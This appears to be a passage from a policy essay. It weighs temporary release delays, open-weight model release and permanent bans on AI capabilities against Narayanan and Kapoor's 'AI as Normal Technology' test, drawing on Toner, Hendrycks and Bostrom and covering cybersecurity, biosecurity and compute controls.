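The delay by itself barely reduces the chance of a catastrophe over ten years. Most of the reduction comes from better defence, and the delay protects society while defenders are still building it. If the same defence took two years to build, a six-month delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe only from about 88% to 80%. A delay therefore helps when it lasts about as long as the preparation, and otherwise mostly postpones the danger. Postponement still has some value because, as Bostrom points out, protective technologies may arrive in the meantime, and even people who thought a disaster inevitable would prefer it later.

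A single company can easily end a voluntary delay for everyone by releasing a comparable model, as events in 2026 showed. O'Reilly's May *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public while Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos, and that some people described GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all." Latent.Space's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna* (2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners while Anthropic was relaxing its controls on Mythos. Defenders who relied on open-weight models lagging behind might have had only a few weeks before attackers could pay for similar abilities, though a company that hosts a model can at least monitor its users.

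Defenders may also know about a buffer and still not use it. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had announced that its models were close to giving such help. She acknowledges that her strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once, a new technique suddenly improved models that people had already downloaded, or infrastructure operators were too slow.

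Toner's position is close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor. All three accept short delays and reject permanent restrictions on access. Toner also reports that when she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they want a permanent barrier.

### Does open release pass the authors' own test?

Narayanan and Kapoor's test for a policy is whether it stays harmless if its assumptions prove wrong. They sort the policies they favour for resilience into four groups and apply the test to each:

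| Group | Examples | If AI is not a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society as a whole | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Foundations for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Still helps |
| Direct preparation | Early warning, incident reports, rewards for defenders who adopt AI | Still helps |
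| Wider access and competition | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several competing regulators | Could make a superintelligence harder to control |

The first three groups contain most of what a government would need to prepare for misuse, and almost everyone in this debate supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth fails the test, so they advise caution and readiness to change course.

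That advice works well for competing regulators, because a government can merge agencies that it once separated. It works badly for open-weight models because a government that changes its mind can block future releases but can't recall the models already in circulation. Those models would also keep improving as people found better ways to use them. To decide on a release, a government therefore has to judge what might happen over many years, which is the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

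Open release can also fail the test without superintelligence. The policy depends on defenders using the same models to protect themselves and on someone paying for repairs. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments will be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions unless they invest heavily in resilience. They admit that governments have done little. If this continues, open release could do harm because officials neglected to protect hospitals and water plants, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the nature of AI.

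A permanent ban fails the test too. If AI is a normal technology, the ban would concentrate power and weaken defenders for no good reason. It would also be harder to reverse than its advocates may suppose, since governments rarely give up new powers quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor ask those who want restrictions to say where they would stop.

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The example supports the paper's warning that fear of a technology produces excessive proposals, but it also shows an ordinary legislature narrowing one.

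A short delay with a fixed end passes the test better than immediate open release or a permanent ban. The public loses a few months' use of a model if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, but governments get a chance to find out if they are wrong before a release that nobody can undo. The delay works only if defenders, including those without a security department, have access during it and the company or government publishes the reason for any extension. Otherwise it could become the permanent restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

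### When the rejection holds and when it fails

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI that finds software flaws counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". Their rejection of nonproliferation therefore depends on facts about each kind of attack, which can change.

| Verdict | Conditions | Closest case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rejection holds | Society can survive individual successes, and defences improve at least as fast as attackers multiply | Phishing, and attacks on well-maintained software |
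| It weakens to delay plus resilience | Defenders can catch up but need time, and developers can delay release for about that long | AI that can break into the networks of hospitals, schools and small suppliers |
| It fails | One success would be catastrophic, no adequate defence is in sight, and restriction would keep the means from most attackers | Expert help in engineering a virus, if laboratory skill stops being a barrier |

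In cybersecurity, the evidence now favours the middle verdict for the most capable models. A delay gives some protection to organisations that have fallen behind on repairs, if they get the money and staff to catch up before it ends. If they don't, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction achieves little, but their alternative isn't protecting anyone either.

The third verdict may apply to biology, but nobody has yet established that it does, since beginners with AI still struggled in the laboratory in 2025. Restriction has a better chance of working here than in cybersecurity, because developers can leave dangerous virology out of a model's training data and few legitimate users would miss it. Since a release can't be undone and one success could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to keep such knowledge out of open-weight models before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. Narayanan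 and Kapoor generally oppose removing knowledge in this way, but their essay allows "limited exceptions", and dangerous virology should be one of them.

Neither side's policy would work if a home computer could run an AI that guided an untrained person through making a pandemic virus and if no vaccine or filter could contain the result. Restricting new models would come too late, and ordinary resilience would be too weak. Controls on DNA, equipment and materials would be the last defense short of the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes. Governments can strengthen those controls now, whichever view of AI they hold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this, as does Toner.

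The conclusion is different for loss of control, because that danger comes from the most advanced systems rather than from a fixed ability that keeps getting cheaper. Toner excludes this danger from her argument for adaptation. She thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can train the world's most powerful models. If AI research becomes largely automated, a government could therefore have good reason to restrict the largest training runs while leaving older and smaller models unrestricted.
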